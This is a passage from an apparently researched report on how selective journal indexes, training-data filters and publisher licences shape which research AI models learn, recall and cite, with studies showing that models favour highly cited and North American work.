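All the percentages so far measure *coverage*, the share of a benchmark's journals that an index includes. To compare regions, researchers often use a *representation ratio*, which is a region's share of the index divided by its share of the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark lists 10,000 journals, and 800 (8%) come from one country. An index includes 2,000 of those journals, and 40 of the 2,000 (2%) come from that country. The country's representation ratio is 2% ÷ 8% = 0.25. A ratio of 1 means that the country has the same share of both lists, and a ratio below 1 means that the index underrepresents it.

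Comparing coverage rates gives the same ratio. The index covers 40 of the country's 800 journals, or 5%, and 2,000 of the 10,000 journals on the full list, or 20%. Dividing 5% by 20% gives 0.25, so a journal from this country is a quarter as likely to be in the index as the average journal on the list. In the seven-country data, the Web of Science ratio is about 0.55 for Finland and 3.4 for Colombia.

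Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri (2025) calculated this ratio, which they called the "Coverage Index", in *Geographical and disciplinary coverage of open access journals*. Their benchmark was ROAD, a directory of open access publications run by the international body that assigns serial numbers. It had 62,701 entries, about nine-tenths of them journals and the rest mostly book series and similar publications. Web of Science covered 9.8% of the entries, Scopus 11.7% and OpenAlex 54.6%. Europe, North America and Oceania had ratios above 1 in both selective indexes, while Africa and Asia had ratios below 1.

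OpenAlex came closer to ROAD's geographical mix overall, with some exceptions. Italian journals made up 7% of ROAD but 1.6% of the ROAD journals in OpenAlex, a ratio of 0.23. Some emerging countries had lower ratios in OpenAlex than in Web of Science or Scopus, and Africa was as underrepresented in OpenAlex as in Scopus.

The ratio in that last finding compares one region with the rest and doesn't measure how much the index covers altogether. OpenAlex includes 4.7 times as many of ROAD's entries as Scopus does. If Africa's ratio is about the same in both, an African journal is nearly five times as likely to be in OpenAlex as in Scopus. The larger database therefore helps someone searching for an African article a great deal, even though African journals make up no larger a share of it.

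A country's ratio can also change when its journals and their coverage stay the same. If researchers added 10,000 Indonesian journals to the imaginary benchmark above, and the index covered none of them, the first country's share of the benchmark would fall from 8% to 4%. Its ratio would double to 0.5, although the index would still cover 40 of its 800 journals.

### What the benchmark includes

Estimates differ between studies mostly because the studies use different benchmarks. Web of Science covers about 24% of the roughly 83,000 active academic journals in Ulrichsweb, and Scopus covers about 28%. Their shares of the journals in ROAD are less than half as large. Ulrichsweb includes subscription journals, which the selective indexes were originally built around, whereas ROAD contains only open access publications, many of them small. Coverage is lower still for journals that use free software.

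Every benchmark reflects choices about what to include. Ulrichsweb may miss local titles, the Directory of Open Access Journals relies on journals to apply, and national registries vary in how often they are updated. Even a very large, automatically compiled database can cover one country poorly. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* shows that OpenAlex held fewer Chinese publications than Web of Science for 2016 to 2020. A researcher who treated OpenAlex as the full record for those years would conclude that Web of Science overrepresented China.

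In all the worldwide comparisons, the selective indexes favour Europe and North America, and in those that record language, they also favour English. How much scholarship the indexes leave out is much less certain. Studies that start from vetted journals, such as those in the Directory of Open Access Journals, give a more cautious estimate of how much reputable scholarship is missing. Studies that start from every publication with a serial number come closer to the total amount of publishing, but they include journals whose absence would matter to few scholars anywhere.

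### Counting journals, articles or authors

How much the selective indexes leave out depends on whether researchers count journals or articles, because a count of journals gives one that publishes ten articles a year the same weight as one that publishes ten thousand. *Scholarly publishing's hidden diversity* (van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière, 2025) compared the flagship indexes of Web of Science with Dimensions for the years 1980 to 2021. Web of Science had 19,445 journals, about a fifth of the 94,248 in Dimensions, but it had around 42 million articles, compared with around 55 million in Dimensions. Journals in Web of Science had published an average of more than 2,000 articles each over the period, and those in Dimensions fewer than 600.

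The same effect appears in Simard and colleagues' data. They counted *authorships* as well as journals. An authorship is one author on one article, so an article by two Brazilians and an American counts twice for Brazil and once for the United States. The selective indexes covered 45% of the diamond journals in natural science and engineering, but those journals accounted for 79% of the authorships in that group. The indexes left out 70% of the fee-charging journals in the social sciences and humanities, but only about a third of the authorships. In diamond journals in the social sciences and humanities, however, most authorships were missing too, except those of authors from rich countries.

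The article count better shows how much text is missing overall, and it makes the loss look far smaller than the journal count does. But it is a poor guide to subjects that only a few small journals cover. Web of Science could omit every journal on a minor crop or a regional legal system without visibly changing a total of 42 million.

### Whose country counts

Researchers can assign a journal to its publisher's country or to its authors' countries. The *South African Journal of Clinical Nutrition* is based in South Africa and invites articles from across Africa, but it is British in a count by publisher, because the Directory of Open Access Journals lists its publisher as Taylor & Francis, in the United Kingdom. When an African or Asian society hands its journal to a large European company, this method moves the journal to Europe, although its editors and authors may be the same.

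Counting authors avoids this but measures something else, because researchers can be well represented in an index that leaves out their country's journals, as were the Mexican authors Garfield counted. Simard and colleagues found that high-income countries had the largest share of authorships in every field and type of journal except diamond journals in the social sciences and humanities, where upper-middle-income countries led. Low-income countries had under 1% of authorships in natural science and engineering. That figure covers all the directory's journals for which the team had author data, including those missing from both selective indexes, so the indexes' choices cannot be the main cause of the low share.

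### With or without the Emerging Sources list

The last choice is whether to count ESCI as part of Web of Science. In the seven-country study, excluding ESCI lowers Web of Science's coverage from 8.5% to 2.5%. Colombia drops from first place, with nearly 29%, to fourth, with under 3%, and Finland rises from last to third. ESCI has brought many Latin American journals into Web of Science, but not into its most prestigious part.

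Leaving ESCI out also makes the database look more English. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies Between OpenAlex* (2025) compared records found in both OpenAlex and the flagship indexes. Nearly all of these records were in English, and the paper notes that ESCI would have added more in other languages. Van Bellen and colleagues also used only the flagship indexes, so the gap they found between 94,248 journals and 19,445 includes some that Clarivate does cover. Simard and colleagues observe that earlier studies usually left ESCI out. Those studies therefore describe a smaller and more English Web of Science than the one Clarivate now sells.

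## How scholarly text is chosen for training models

Developers have taken scholarly text for training from open collections of research papers, publishers who sold them licences, and filtered web crawls. They have also used Wikipedia, which summarises and cites research. The published rules for the main open collections contain no reference to Web of Science or Scopus, which are selective journal indexes. Articles are left out for other reasons, mainly because they are not in English or because software cannot obtain their text. Many of the journals affected are also missing from these indexes, but they would lose articles this way even if the indexes did not exist.

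### Open collections of research papers

In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a collection of 81.1 million English-language papers. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *S2ORC* that they began with records of roughly 200 million papers from publishers, archives, another academic database and the open web. They removed 80 million for which they had almost no text, because the publisher had supplied no abstract and they had no PDF. After two minor checks, they tested the remaining papers for English and removed the 15.2 million that failed, about one in six. They did this to reduce the errors their software made when extracting text from PDFs.

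The researchers included only the abstracts of most of the 81.1 million papers. They included the full text of 8.1 million that they could identify as open access. A paper qualified if it came from arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, or from a smaller archive for computational linguistics. It also qualified if Unpaywall, a database of free articles, listed its DOI, the identifier that publishers register for an article. The researchers had PDFs of another 20.8 million papers but left out the main text because they could not establish that it was free.

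The open access rule can favour journals that the selective indexes leave out. A diamond journal in English could contribute whole articles, while an American subscription journal in Scopus contributed only abstracts. But the diamond journal needed DOIs unless one of the archives held its articles, and registering DOIs takes money and staff time.

According to the Allen Institute for AI, the corpus had grown to 136 million papers and 12 million full texts by the July 2020 release, partly because the researchers had relaxed the rule about missing text. The institute has rebuilt the corpus continuously since January 2023. The wider Semantic Scholar database still leans towards English. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which used the database to study half a million papers, warns that it "primarily covers English-language publications".

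Two of the institute's researchers also produced a version specifically for training language models. Soldaini and Lo (2023), in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset*, list the rules they applied to full texts and to abstracts:

| | Full texts | Titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English must be the most common language among the paragraphs | English abstract; title in English or made up of words common in English |
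| Length | At least 500 words and five paragraphs | Abstract of 50 to 1,000 words |
| Date | After 1969 | After 1969 |
| Garbled text | Remove sections whose words are extremely rare in English | Remove abstracts that fail the same test or, in the second version, show scanning errors |
| Papers before filtering | 11.3 million | 91.1 million |
| Papers kept in the second version | 8.3 million | 30.7 million |

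Under these rules, a Brazilian article in Portuguese with an English abstract is excluded as a full text but can still enter as an abstract. A model trained on the collection could then learn the main finding but not the methods or the local detail. Full texts make up about a fifth of the documents but contain 86% of the words. Soldaini and Lo also removed tables from the full texts, so a hospital's infection rate that appears only in a table is missing from the collection, whether the paper is Ghanaian or British.

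The selective indexes may have influenced this collection indirectly. Both require English abstracts, so an editor in Brazil who has translated abstracts to satisfy Scopus has also made them eligible for the collection. But the English-only rule still excluded the rest of each Portuguese-language article, even when Scopus covered the journal.

*Dolma* (2024), an open training collection of three trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), took its academic papers from peS2o without further filtering. These papers, about 42 billion words, made up only a small part of the total.

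The Pile, an earlier collection, drew on fewer scholarly sources. Gao, Biderman and colleagues describe it in *The Pile* as 825 gibibytes of English text in 22 parts. It included papers from arXiv and PubMed Central, where a Colombian law journal or an Indonesian education journal would rarely appear, however good it was.

Some developers looked beyond English. The BigScience project, which built the multilingual model Bloom, added papers from HAL, a French research archive. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents a multilingual collection and describes several other recent collections of openly licensed text, all in English.

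### Licences sold by large publishers

These open collections leave out much of the text in subscription journals, and publishers have begun selling that text for model training. Website owners have also made free copying harder. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawlers' use of 45% of C4, a collection of web text.

Taylor & Francis, a British academic publisher, sold Microsoft access to its content in 2024 for an initial £8 million ($10 million). According to The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024* (2024), its parent company, Informa, soon had a second AI partner and expected £58 million ($75 million) from such partnerships that year. In *New Info on Taylor & Francis (Informa), the Academic Market, and AI*, Price (2024) reports asking Informa for the second partner's name without getting it. Informa wrote in its *Group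 Chief Executive's review* of March 2026 that "several leading AI technology companies" paid over $75 million in 2024 for access to "certain archive Taylor & Francis data and content" to train language models. Informa did not expect to earn as much from such deals in 2025.

None of this shows how many journal articles the buyers received. The Bookseller described the Microsoft deal as a sale of book data, while Times Higher Education reported it gave access to content from Taylor & Francis, a division that also includes Routledge journals.

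MarketBeat reports that four developers of language models have licensed content from Wiley, an American publisher, for training, most of them more than once. Wiley's AI revenue rose from $23 million in its 2024 financial year to $49 million in 2026, and Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails 'breakout year'* puts the total so far at more than $110 million. The income is uneven, as Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) gives $29 million for the first quarter of the 2026 financial year alone, more than half of that year's AI revenue. Wiley also has 19 corporate subscribers to a regular feed of content for AI, including seven of the ten largest drug companies.

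Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* lists scholarly publishers' AI licensing deals, with the buyer and price where they are public. When the tracker began in October 2024, it covered six major publishers. Roger Schonfeld, who helped create it, thought several other deals probably remained secret, according to Digital Scholarship's *Publishers are Selling Papers to Train AIs*. Boston College's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI* names Sage, Oxford University Press and De Gruyter Brill among the publishers with deals agreed or in preparation, and notes that some publishers asked each author for permission while others signed on behalf of all their authors. In a consultancy's *AI Licensing Deal Tracker*, Logue (2026) found more than 90 public deals by June 2026, but these cover professional information of all kinds.

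A licence covers whatever the publisher has the right to sell, so neither the publisher nor the buyer needs to consult an index. The licensed text probably overlaps with the indexes anyway, because the biggest commercial publishers' journals make up much of Web of Science and Scopus. The overlap isn't complete, however. For example, Taylor & Francis publishes the *South African Journal of Clinical Nutrition*, so its licences could include some African journals.

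Developers may be able to copy articles from a Nigerian medical association's free journal without paying, but no sales team is offering them those articles in a clean, complete file. Wiley now licenses other publishers' content through a service called Nexus, according to AllMind's *Q4 2026 John Wiley & Sons Inc Earnings Call*, and smaller publishers could in principle use it to reach AI companies. So far, the known licensing deals have most likely raised the proportion of indexed journals in training text. Measuring the change would require knowing which articles the buyers received and how much of them they used.

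### Wikipedia's use of the indexes

Developers train models on Wikipedia articles, as *Dolma*'s developers did with the English and Simple English editions. Some also use Wikipedia articles, or the pages they cite, as examples of good writing when they filter the rest of the web.

Wikipedia editors use selective indexes directly for the limited purpose of deciding which journals should have their own articles. Under the criteria in an informal Wikipedia essay, *Notability (academic journals)*, a journal qualifies if it is either influential in its subject, often cited by reliable sources, or historically important. According to the essay, the usual way to establish influence is to show that a selective index covers the journal. Its examples are Scopus and two of the flagship indexes of Web of Science.

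An impact factor usually counts too, but not for a journal indexed only in ESCI, which the essay classes as non-selective. A listing in Google Scholar or the Directory of Open Access Journals is not enough. Most of the directory's diamond journals are in neither selective index, so they must qualify another way. The essay uses the *Nepali Mathematical Sciences Report* as its example of a journal that should not have its own article and recommends that editors mention it in the article on the Nepal Mathematical Society instead.

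The essay has no official force, and it acknowledges that the wider community has not agreed that indexing is a suitable test. Editors still use it often when they debate whether to delete an article about a journal. *Which academic journals should have articles on Wikipedia?* (2024) counts more than 100,000 words of argument on the essay's discussion page. The same work explains that editors want a special test because very few journals meet Wikipedia's general standard, as scholars seldom write at length about journals other than their own.

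The effect on a language model is probably small. If a journal has no encyclopedia article, the training text contains less about the journal, but editors can still cite its papers in other articles. The essay also warns that a journal's notability is not the same as the quality of its research.

Wikipedia's official guideline on medical sources, *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, recommended in its 2020 version that editors rely on reviews in reputable medical journals, textbooks and statements from national or international expert bodies. Editors were generally to avoid single studies, regardless of where the researchers worked. They would therefore normally not cite a survey of infections in Ghanaian hospitals until a review had included it. If reviewers searched only selective indexes that left out the survey's journal, the survey might never be cited. A national guideline from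 Ghana, however, could be cited immediately.

Wikipedia's guidance for medical editors also covers how to check whether a journal is in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's selective index. The library selects journals for MEDLINE separately from Scopus, so a journal missing from Scopus may still be in MEDLINE.

Editors of medical articles have heavily cited high-impact journals, including general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. These citations do not show which countries' scholars the editors favour, because a team in Lagos can publish in *Nature*.

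### Filters that score web pages

Developers get most of their training text by crawling the web. According to Langlais and colleagues, general crawls mostly collect web pages rather than PDFs, so they often capture only the abstract of a scientific paper. A journal that publishes its articles only as PDFs may contribute little more than abstracts.

Developers then discard pages that look low in quality. Some train a small program, called a classifier, to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text, and favour the pages that most resemble the good examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI took its good examples from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. For the first LLaMA model, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. Other filters apply fixed rules about length, repetition and common English words. Developers who want an English model also run a program that detects the language.

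In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested how ten such filters treat pages from different parts of the world. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and took one other page at random from each. They used the places people named on their "about" pages to assign about 6.5 million of the sites to a country, with an estimated accuracy of 91%. They then ran each filter on the sample pages and compared how many it removed from each region.

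Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The largest difference came from CLD2, a language detector. When the researchers removed the roughly 5% of pages that it scored as least English, they were 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The gap was much smaller with the fixed rules that the AI company DeepMind had used for its Gopher model. Those rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe.

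Part of the difference came from subject matter, because many of the Eastern Asian sites sell equipment, and product lists score badly everywhere. But after the researchers controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores from all four language detectors. When they read the paragraphs the detectors had marked as not English, they found two causes. Some paragraphs were in English but full of local names for people, places and products. Others were in another language, because the page included a translation or mixed two languages. The detectors usually score a whole page at once, so a Chinese paragraph can cause the English paragraphs on the same page to be excluded too.

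This regional pattern only partly resembles the one in the selective indexes. Asia does badly in both, but Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. Pages from Central Asia survived the Gopher rules about as often as pages from Northern Europe. A filter that reflected Web of Science's selection of journals would be unlikely to produce that result.

Lucy and colleagues tested only web pages, and journal articles may fare differently. Four of the five quality scorers kept 20 to 26% of pages from sites about research and universities when they kept only 10% of pages overall, so academic writing seems to do well on these tests. But CLD2, the language detector, removed 8% of such pages, compared with about 5% overall. Lo and colleagues used CLD2 with a strict threshold to decide which papers were in English. An English-language article from Indonesia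 that quotes interviews in the original language could therefore be removed for the same reason as the web pages. The web sample also contained only pages that another detector had already judged to be probably English, so it understates the effect on multilingual sites.

### What developers do not publish

The open collections are well documented because their makers wanted other researchers to use them. The leading AI companies do not publish their training mixtures, and Lucy and colleagues found that descriptions of commercial models are often too vague to reproduce the filtering. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company still uses peS2o or has replaced it with a much larger collection of its own, possibly in many languages.

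AI companies might use journal indexes directly when choosing training text. A company could check licensed or crawled articles against a list of Scopus journals, or train a model on papers from high-impact journals more often than on others. Either step would build the indexes' choices into pretraining, but no public evidence establishes that any company has done this. Another company could have collected every article on African Journals Online, which would weaken the effect of the indexes, but outsiders would not be able to see that either.

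Even a complete list of sources would not show how much a developer used each one. For GPT-3, OpenAI used quality scores to set how likely each page was to be included, without a fixed cutoff. Two companies could start from the same articles and give them very different weight.

Researchers can prompt a trained model to see which studies it recalls. If it does not recall a Ghanaian survey, a language filter may have removed the article, or the journal may never have registered a DOI. The article may also have been in the training text, but too few other texts mentioned it for the model to retain its findings.

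## Which papers and scholars models recall without searching

To find out what a model has retained from its training text, researchers turn off its search tools and ask it for references or for facts about particular scholars. In these tests, models suggest highly cited papers far more often than researchers cite them. In the largest test to compare regions, three models recognised physicists in North America roughly three times as often as similar physicists in Africa. None of the tests compares articles in selectively indexed journals with similar articles outside them, so they offer only indirect evidence about indexing.

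### Filling in masked citations

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, collected 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, the text of each paper up to the end of the introduction, with the citations masked so that only their positions showed. They asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each citation, and ran the whole test five times. All the papers went online after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have learned their reference lists.

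About 64% of the references GPT-4 suggested matched a real paper in Semantic Scholar, and the rest appeared to be invented. Only 7% were the paper originally cited at that point. The real papers it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references.

Some of this gap could arise because authors cite recent work, which has had little time to collect citations. The researchers compared suggestions and genuine references from the same period, and found the gap in every period. It also persisted when they controlled for title length, number of authors and place of publication. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, gave similar results, although more of the works they suggested existed.

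GPT-4 was also more likely to invent a reference when the authors had cited an obscure work. It could therefore replace a little-cited paper with a nonexistent one, as well as with a famous one.

### Whole reference lists

Machine learning is a single, fast-moving field, so the same group ran a broader test. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 papers from many fields, published between 1999 and 2021. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper contained. Of the about 275,000 references it suggested, 43% matched a record in SciSciNet, a large database of scientific papers. The share of real papers was probably higher, because the matching was strict and a real article missing from the database would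 count as invented.

About 90% of GPT-4o's matched suggestions were among the 10% most cited papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate in the real reference lists. Because these rankings compare papers of the same field and age, a preference for older papers or heavily cited fields cannot explain the result.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o generates references to papers of every kind but gets only the famous ones right. To allow for this, the researchers shortened the real reference lists. If a paper had 30 references and GPT-4o produced 12 that existed, they compared those 12 with the 12 most cited of the 30. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations.

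GPT-4o's suggestions fitted the papers' subjects about as well as the real references did, by a measure of similarity in meaning, so they were not just a list of famous papers. They also included fewer of the authors' own earlier papers, which may be an improvement. But 29% of the matched suggestions also appeared in GPT-4o's list for another paper. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among the ten journals it suggested most but not among the ten the authors cited most. The reverse was true of *PLOS ONE*, a very large American journal, so the shift was towards prestigious journals, not simply American ones.

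All 10,000 papers came from journals in the top quartile of their rankings, so the test does not show which references GPT-4o would suggest for an article in an unindexed Indonesian journal. Such an article might cite many local sources.

### From highly cited work to favoured regions

Neither study compared countries, but the probable cause of models' preference for cited work gives a reason to expect a regional effect. If a thousand papers cite an article, its title and authors appear in a thousand bibliographies, and models tend to reproduce details that recur in their training text. Algaba and colleagues offer this explanation only as a plausible hypothesis.

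If they are right, recall depends on how often an article appears in the text a developer has collected, which may differ from how often scholars have cited it. The hypothetical journals in Surabaya and Leeds each receive 60 citations a year, but 50 of the Surabaya journal's come from Indonesian journals outside the index. If a training collection included articles from indexed journals but not from unindexed ones, a model trained on it would encounter 50 of each year's citations to the Leeds journal and only 10 of those to the Surabaya journal. It would probably recall the Leeds articles more easily, even if it had learned nothing about either journal's country.

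An English-only filter could produce much the same imbalance even without selective indexing, since many of the missing citations would be in Indonesian. There is therefore good reason to expect models to favour work that English-language articles often cite. The evidence that selective indexing contributes to the imbalance is weaker, since it rests mainly on authors' tendency to cite indexed journals.

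Models should recall a Brazilian article with thousands of citations in English as readily as an American one. They are most likely to miss articles that matter a great deal to a few people, such as a survey of infections in Ghanaian hospitals. A model answering from memory may well fail to name that survey, even when it is the best evidence available.

### Asking for research about a country

*Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025) tested how well AI models recall research about particular places. The researchers asked four models for journal articles on how people in each of ten countries look for, use and share information. The models were DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, released between March 2024 and February 2025. The researchers requested 20 real articles at a time, with their DOIs. They collected 3,451 references and checked with Crossref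 whether the DOIs existed.

About half of the DOIs for Britain and South Korea were invalid, compared with more than 80% of those for India and Bangladesh. Nearly all of Gemini's DOIs for Bangladesh were invalid. The references for India and Bangladesh also looked the most complete, almost always with an author, title, year, journal and DOI, so a student would have had little reason to suspect them.

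A country's income level was consistently but modestly associated with invalid DOIs. The association was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly weaker than the association with the choice of model (0.20). The sample contained no low-income countries, where the problem might be worse.

The researchers checked only the DOIs, but many genuine articles from poorer countries don't have one. In one issue of a Kenyan eye-health journal, 45% of the references lacked a DOI. A model that remembered such an article and followed the instruction to supply a DOI would have had to invent it, and the researchers would then have counted the reference as false. A valid DOI might also belong to a different article. So the test shows that models give less usable references for some countries, but not how much of the difference comes from failing to recall the research itself.

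### Recognising individual scholars

Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) tested recall more directly in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*. They gave three models from 2024 the names of 100,000 physicists listed in OpenAlex and asked them to describe each physicist's research, institutions, collaborators and main contributions, or to reply "Not recognized". They then checked the answers against the physicists' records.

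The table shows the estimated chance of recognition for physicists with similar citation counts, publication counts and career stages. The last column gives the chance that such a physicist has a Wikipedia page.

| Region | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 3.28% | 1.64% | 1.02% | 1.63% |
| Western Europe | 2.30% | 1.09% | 0.58% | 1.06% |
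| Oceania | 2.30% | 1.26% | 0.59% | 1.42% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.04% | 0.83% | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| Latin America | 1.21% | 0.41% | 0.26% | 0.53% |
| Africa | 0.90% | 0.60% | 0.37% | 0.55% |
| Asia | 0.78% | 0.65% | 0.31% | 0.60% |

The models recognised few physicists in any region, but they recognised those in North America 2.5 to 4.2 times as often as those in Asia, Africa or Latin America, depending on the model. The African estimates are imprecise, though even their upper limits fall below the North American figures.

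Liu and colleagues conclude that the models amplify underrepresentation compared with Wikipedia. Their evidence is clear for women, because Wikipedia showed no significant gender gap after the same adjustments and all three models did. It is much less clear for regions. North American physicists are 2.7 to 3.1 times as likely to have a Wikipedia page as those in Asia, Africa or Latin America, which is within the range for the models. The models may largely reproduce a regional imbalance that already exists in public sources.

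Adjusting for citations probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that leading scientific countries receive more citations than others doing similar work. If an Indian physicist has fewer citations than an American one for equally good research, the adjustment treats part of that disadvantage as a difference in merit.

Some of the low Asian figures could come from ambiguous names rather than regional differences in the training text. The question contained only the physicist's name, and many Chinese names become identical when written in Roman letters. A model could know a good deal about a physicist in Shanghai and still be unable to tell which of several people with that name was meant.

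The same study found some evidence that training text affects recognition. Claude 3's training data ended in October 2023 and Claude 3.5's in April 2024. Between those dates, 53 of the physicists got Wikipedia pages. Claude was 27 percentage points more likely to recognise them than to recognise similar physicists without new pages. But people often get a page after winning a prize or appearing in the news, so other new text about them may also have helped.

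### Remembering who worked with whom

In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked models to list scholars' coauthors. They chose 1,596 scholars from ten fields and eight world regions. Half had many citations for their group and half had few, though all had more than 100. The models were Mixtral 8x7B (2023), DeepSeek R1 (2025) and Llama 4 Scout (2025). A score of 1 meant a model had named all the coauthors it could be expected to name.

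Measured against OpenAlex, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for highly cited scholars and 0.35 for the others, under a lenient rule that counted two surnames as the same if they were 60% alike. When the researchers required 90% similarity, the scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, so the advantage of highly cited scholars grew from twofold to more than threefold.

The regional results are harder to interpret because the study mainly compared highly cited and less cited scholars within each region. Measured against Google Scholar's coauthor lists, DeepSeek R1 showed no clear gap between the two groups in sub-Saharan Africa, and neither did Mixtral in North Africa. The journal version, *Remembering unequally* (2026), describes such results as "more balanced". A summary of the work in *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search (GAI&AS)* (2026) takes them as a sign that more balanced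 training data can reduce disparities.

A small gap alone does not establish that, because a model that recalls both groups poorly will also show a small gap. The African exceptions disappear when OpenAlex is the standard, and Llama 4 Scout showed a significant gap in sub-Saharan Africa by both standards. The researchers also discarded the most complete failures of recall, in which a model declined to name anyone or gave a list with no basis in the records. If these failures were more common for African scholars, the published scores would not reflect this.

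### Recommending universities

Models may favour the same countries when asked about institutions. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral) to recommend universities for a master's degree to 360 imaginary students, who differed in nationality, gender and wealth. Each student wanted three universities that were likely to accept them.

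Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and Britain, which together have 19% of the universities in the ranking the researchers used as their catalogue. India scored zero for all three models on a measure combining the range and standing of the universities recommended. It still scored zero when the prompt asked for universities easy to reach from the student's home region.

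Students often go to America or Britain for a master's degree, so some of this imbalance may reflect ordinary advice. The catalogue was also a commercial ranking with its own omissions. The test is weak evidence about journal articles, but it shows that a model can favour a few countries even when the question includes the user's nationality.

### A study that found no country gap

In *Who Gets Recommended?* (January 2025), Tian, Liu and colleagues reported a different result. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. They compared the answers with their own lists of 50 leading scholars per area, compiled from citation counts and expert judgement. The models' lists included slightly more scholars from developing countries, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest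 that the developers may have trained the models to reduce bias.

The choice of benchmark explains much of the disagreement with the physicist study. A model that copied the citation ranking exactly would pass this test, because the ranking was the main basis for the correct answers. The test can therefore detect only a country preference beyond the regional bias already present among the most cited scholars.

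The same difference explains why the studies seem to conflict over citations. Tian and colleagues found that the papers their models recommended had fewer citations on average than the benchmark papers, which were the leading papers in a field. Both studies by Algaba's group found that the models' suggestions had more citations than the papers in ordinary reference lists. GPT-4o's suggestions could easily have more citations than ordinary references but fewer than leading papers.

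Fame also affects which scholars models recall. A list of 50 names covers only the top of a field, while most of the 100,000 physicists are little known outside their specialty. Liu and colleagues found that different models' answers agreed much more about physicists with over 10,000 citations. A model could recall the leading scholars of every country and still recall far fewer lesser-known scholars in Africa than in America.

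The grouping of countries could also hide a gap. The study counted a country as developed only if its Human Development Index was "very high", so China counted as developing. China is a leader in AI research, so a list could contain many Chinese scholars and no African ones and still appear balanced. With only 50 names in each area, the test could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

Both results may therefore be correct. When someone asks for the leading figures in AI, a model may add no country bias beyond what is already in the citation rankings. That may not hold when a researcher is looking for work by less famous scholars.

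### Tests of newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those tested, but the earlier results give some reason to doubt that general improvement removes the bias. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 invented fewer references than GPT-4 but showed the same preference for highly cited papers. DeepSeek R1 recalled highly cited scholars' coauthors better than Mixtral did, yet both scored 0.35 for less cited scholars. These comparisons cover only a few models, which differ in their training data as well as their abilities.

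In July 2026, Li and Shi published a much broader test in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models, 20 from Western companies and 16 from Chinese ones, what they knew about 4,685 people, software tools and other named things. Each question about a person included a role, affiliation and field, which reduced confusion between people with the same name. Another model then judged whether the answer contained a specific, correct fact that wasn't in the question. Answers about invented people scored almost nothing, so lucky guesses had little effect.

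On average, 40% of the models recognised a given working researcher. Recognition varied by country, and models recognised researchers at the best-known institutions more often than researchers elsewhere with similar citation counts. Among gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, models recognised those who built careers in the United States more often than those who worked outside the English-speaking world. Li and Shi attribute this difference to the English text that an American career produces.

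In their findings, citation measures accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in recognition. In earlier work, Li had linked much of the rest to how unusual a person's name is, whether it is attached to a named tool or method, and how much text the person's subfield produces. The first two have little to do with journal indexing, but they could still put local research at a disadvantage, since a survey of hospital infections seldom has a memorable name.

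The test did not involve generating reference lists, so it does not show whether 2026 models still favour highly cited papers as strongly as GPT-4o did.

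## Which literature AI search tools look in and cite

A model that can search can cite articles it has not memorized, but only those the search returns. Elsevier and Clarivate have built assistants that search the companies' own selective indexes. Most independent research tools search wider databases, mainly Semantic Scholar, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT search the web.

### Assistants built on the selective indexes

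Elsevier's assistant, Scopus AI, works entirely from Scopus. According to *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)*, it turns a question into numbers representing its meaning, compares these with the abstracts of documents published since 2003, and picks the closest matches. A language model then writes a summary that cites up to 20 papers, or draws on up to 40 in the longer versions. Elsevier instructs the model to prioritise papers by relevance, recency and citation count, among other factors.

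An article from a journal outside Scopus cannot appear in the summary, however relevant it is. According to an earlier Elsevier FAQ, *Scopus AI* (2024), the tool will tell users if Scopus has no papers on their subject. An agronomist who gets that reply about a crop disease in Ghana may conclude that nobody has studied it. A partial gap is harder to notice. If Scopus covers three foreign papers on the disease and omits ten Ghanaian ones, the summary will draw only on the three, though Elsevier describes its summaries as based on "a consensus from the academic literature".

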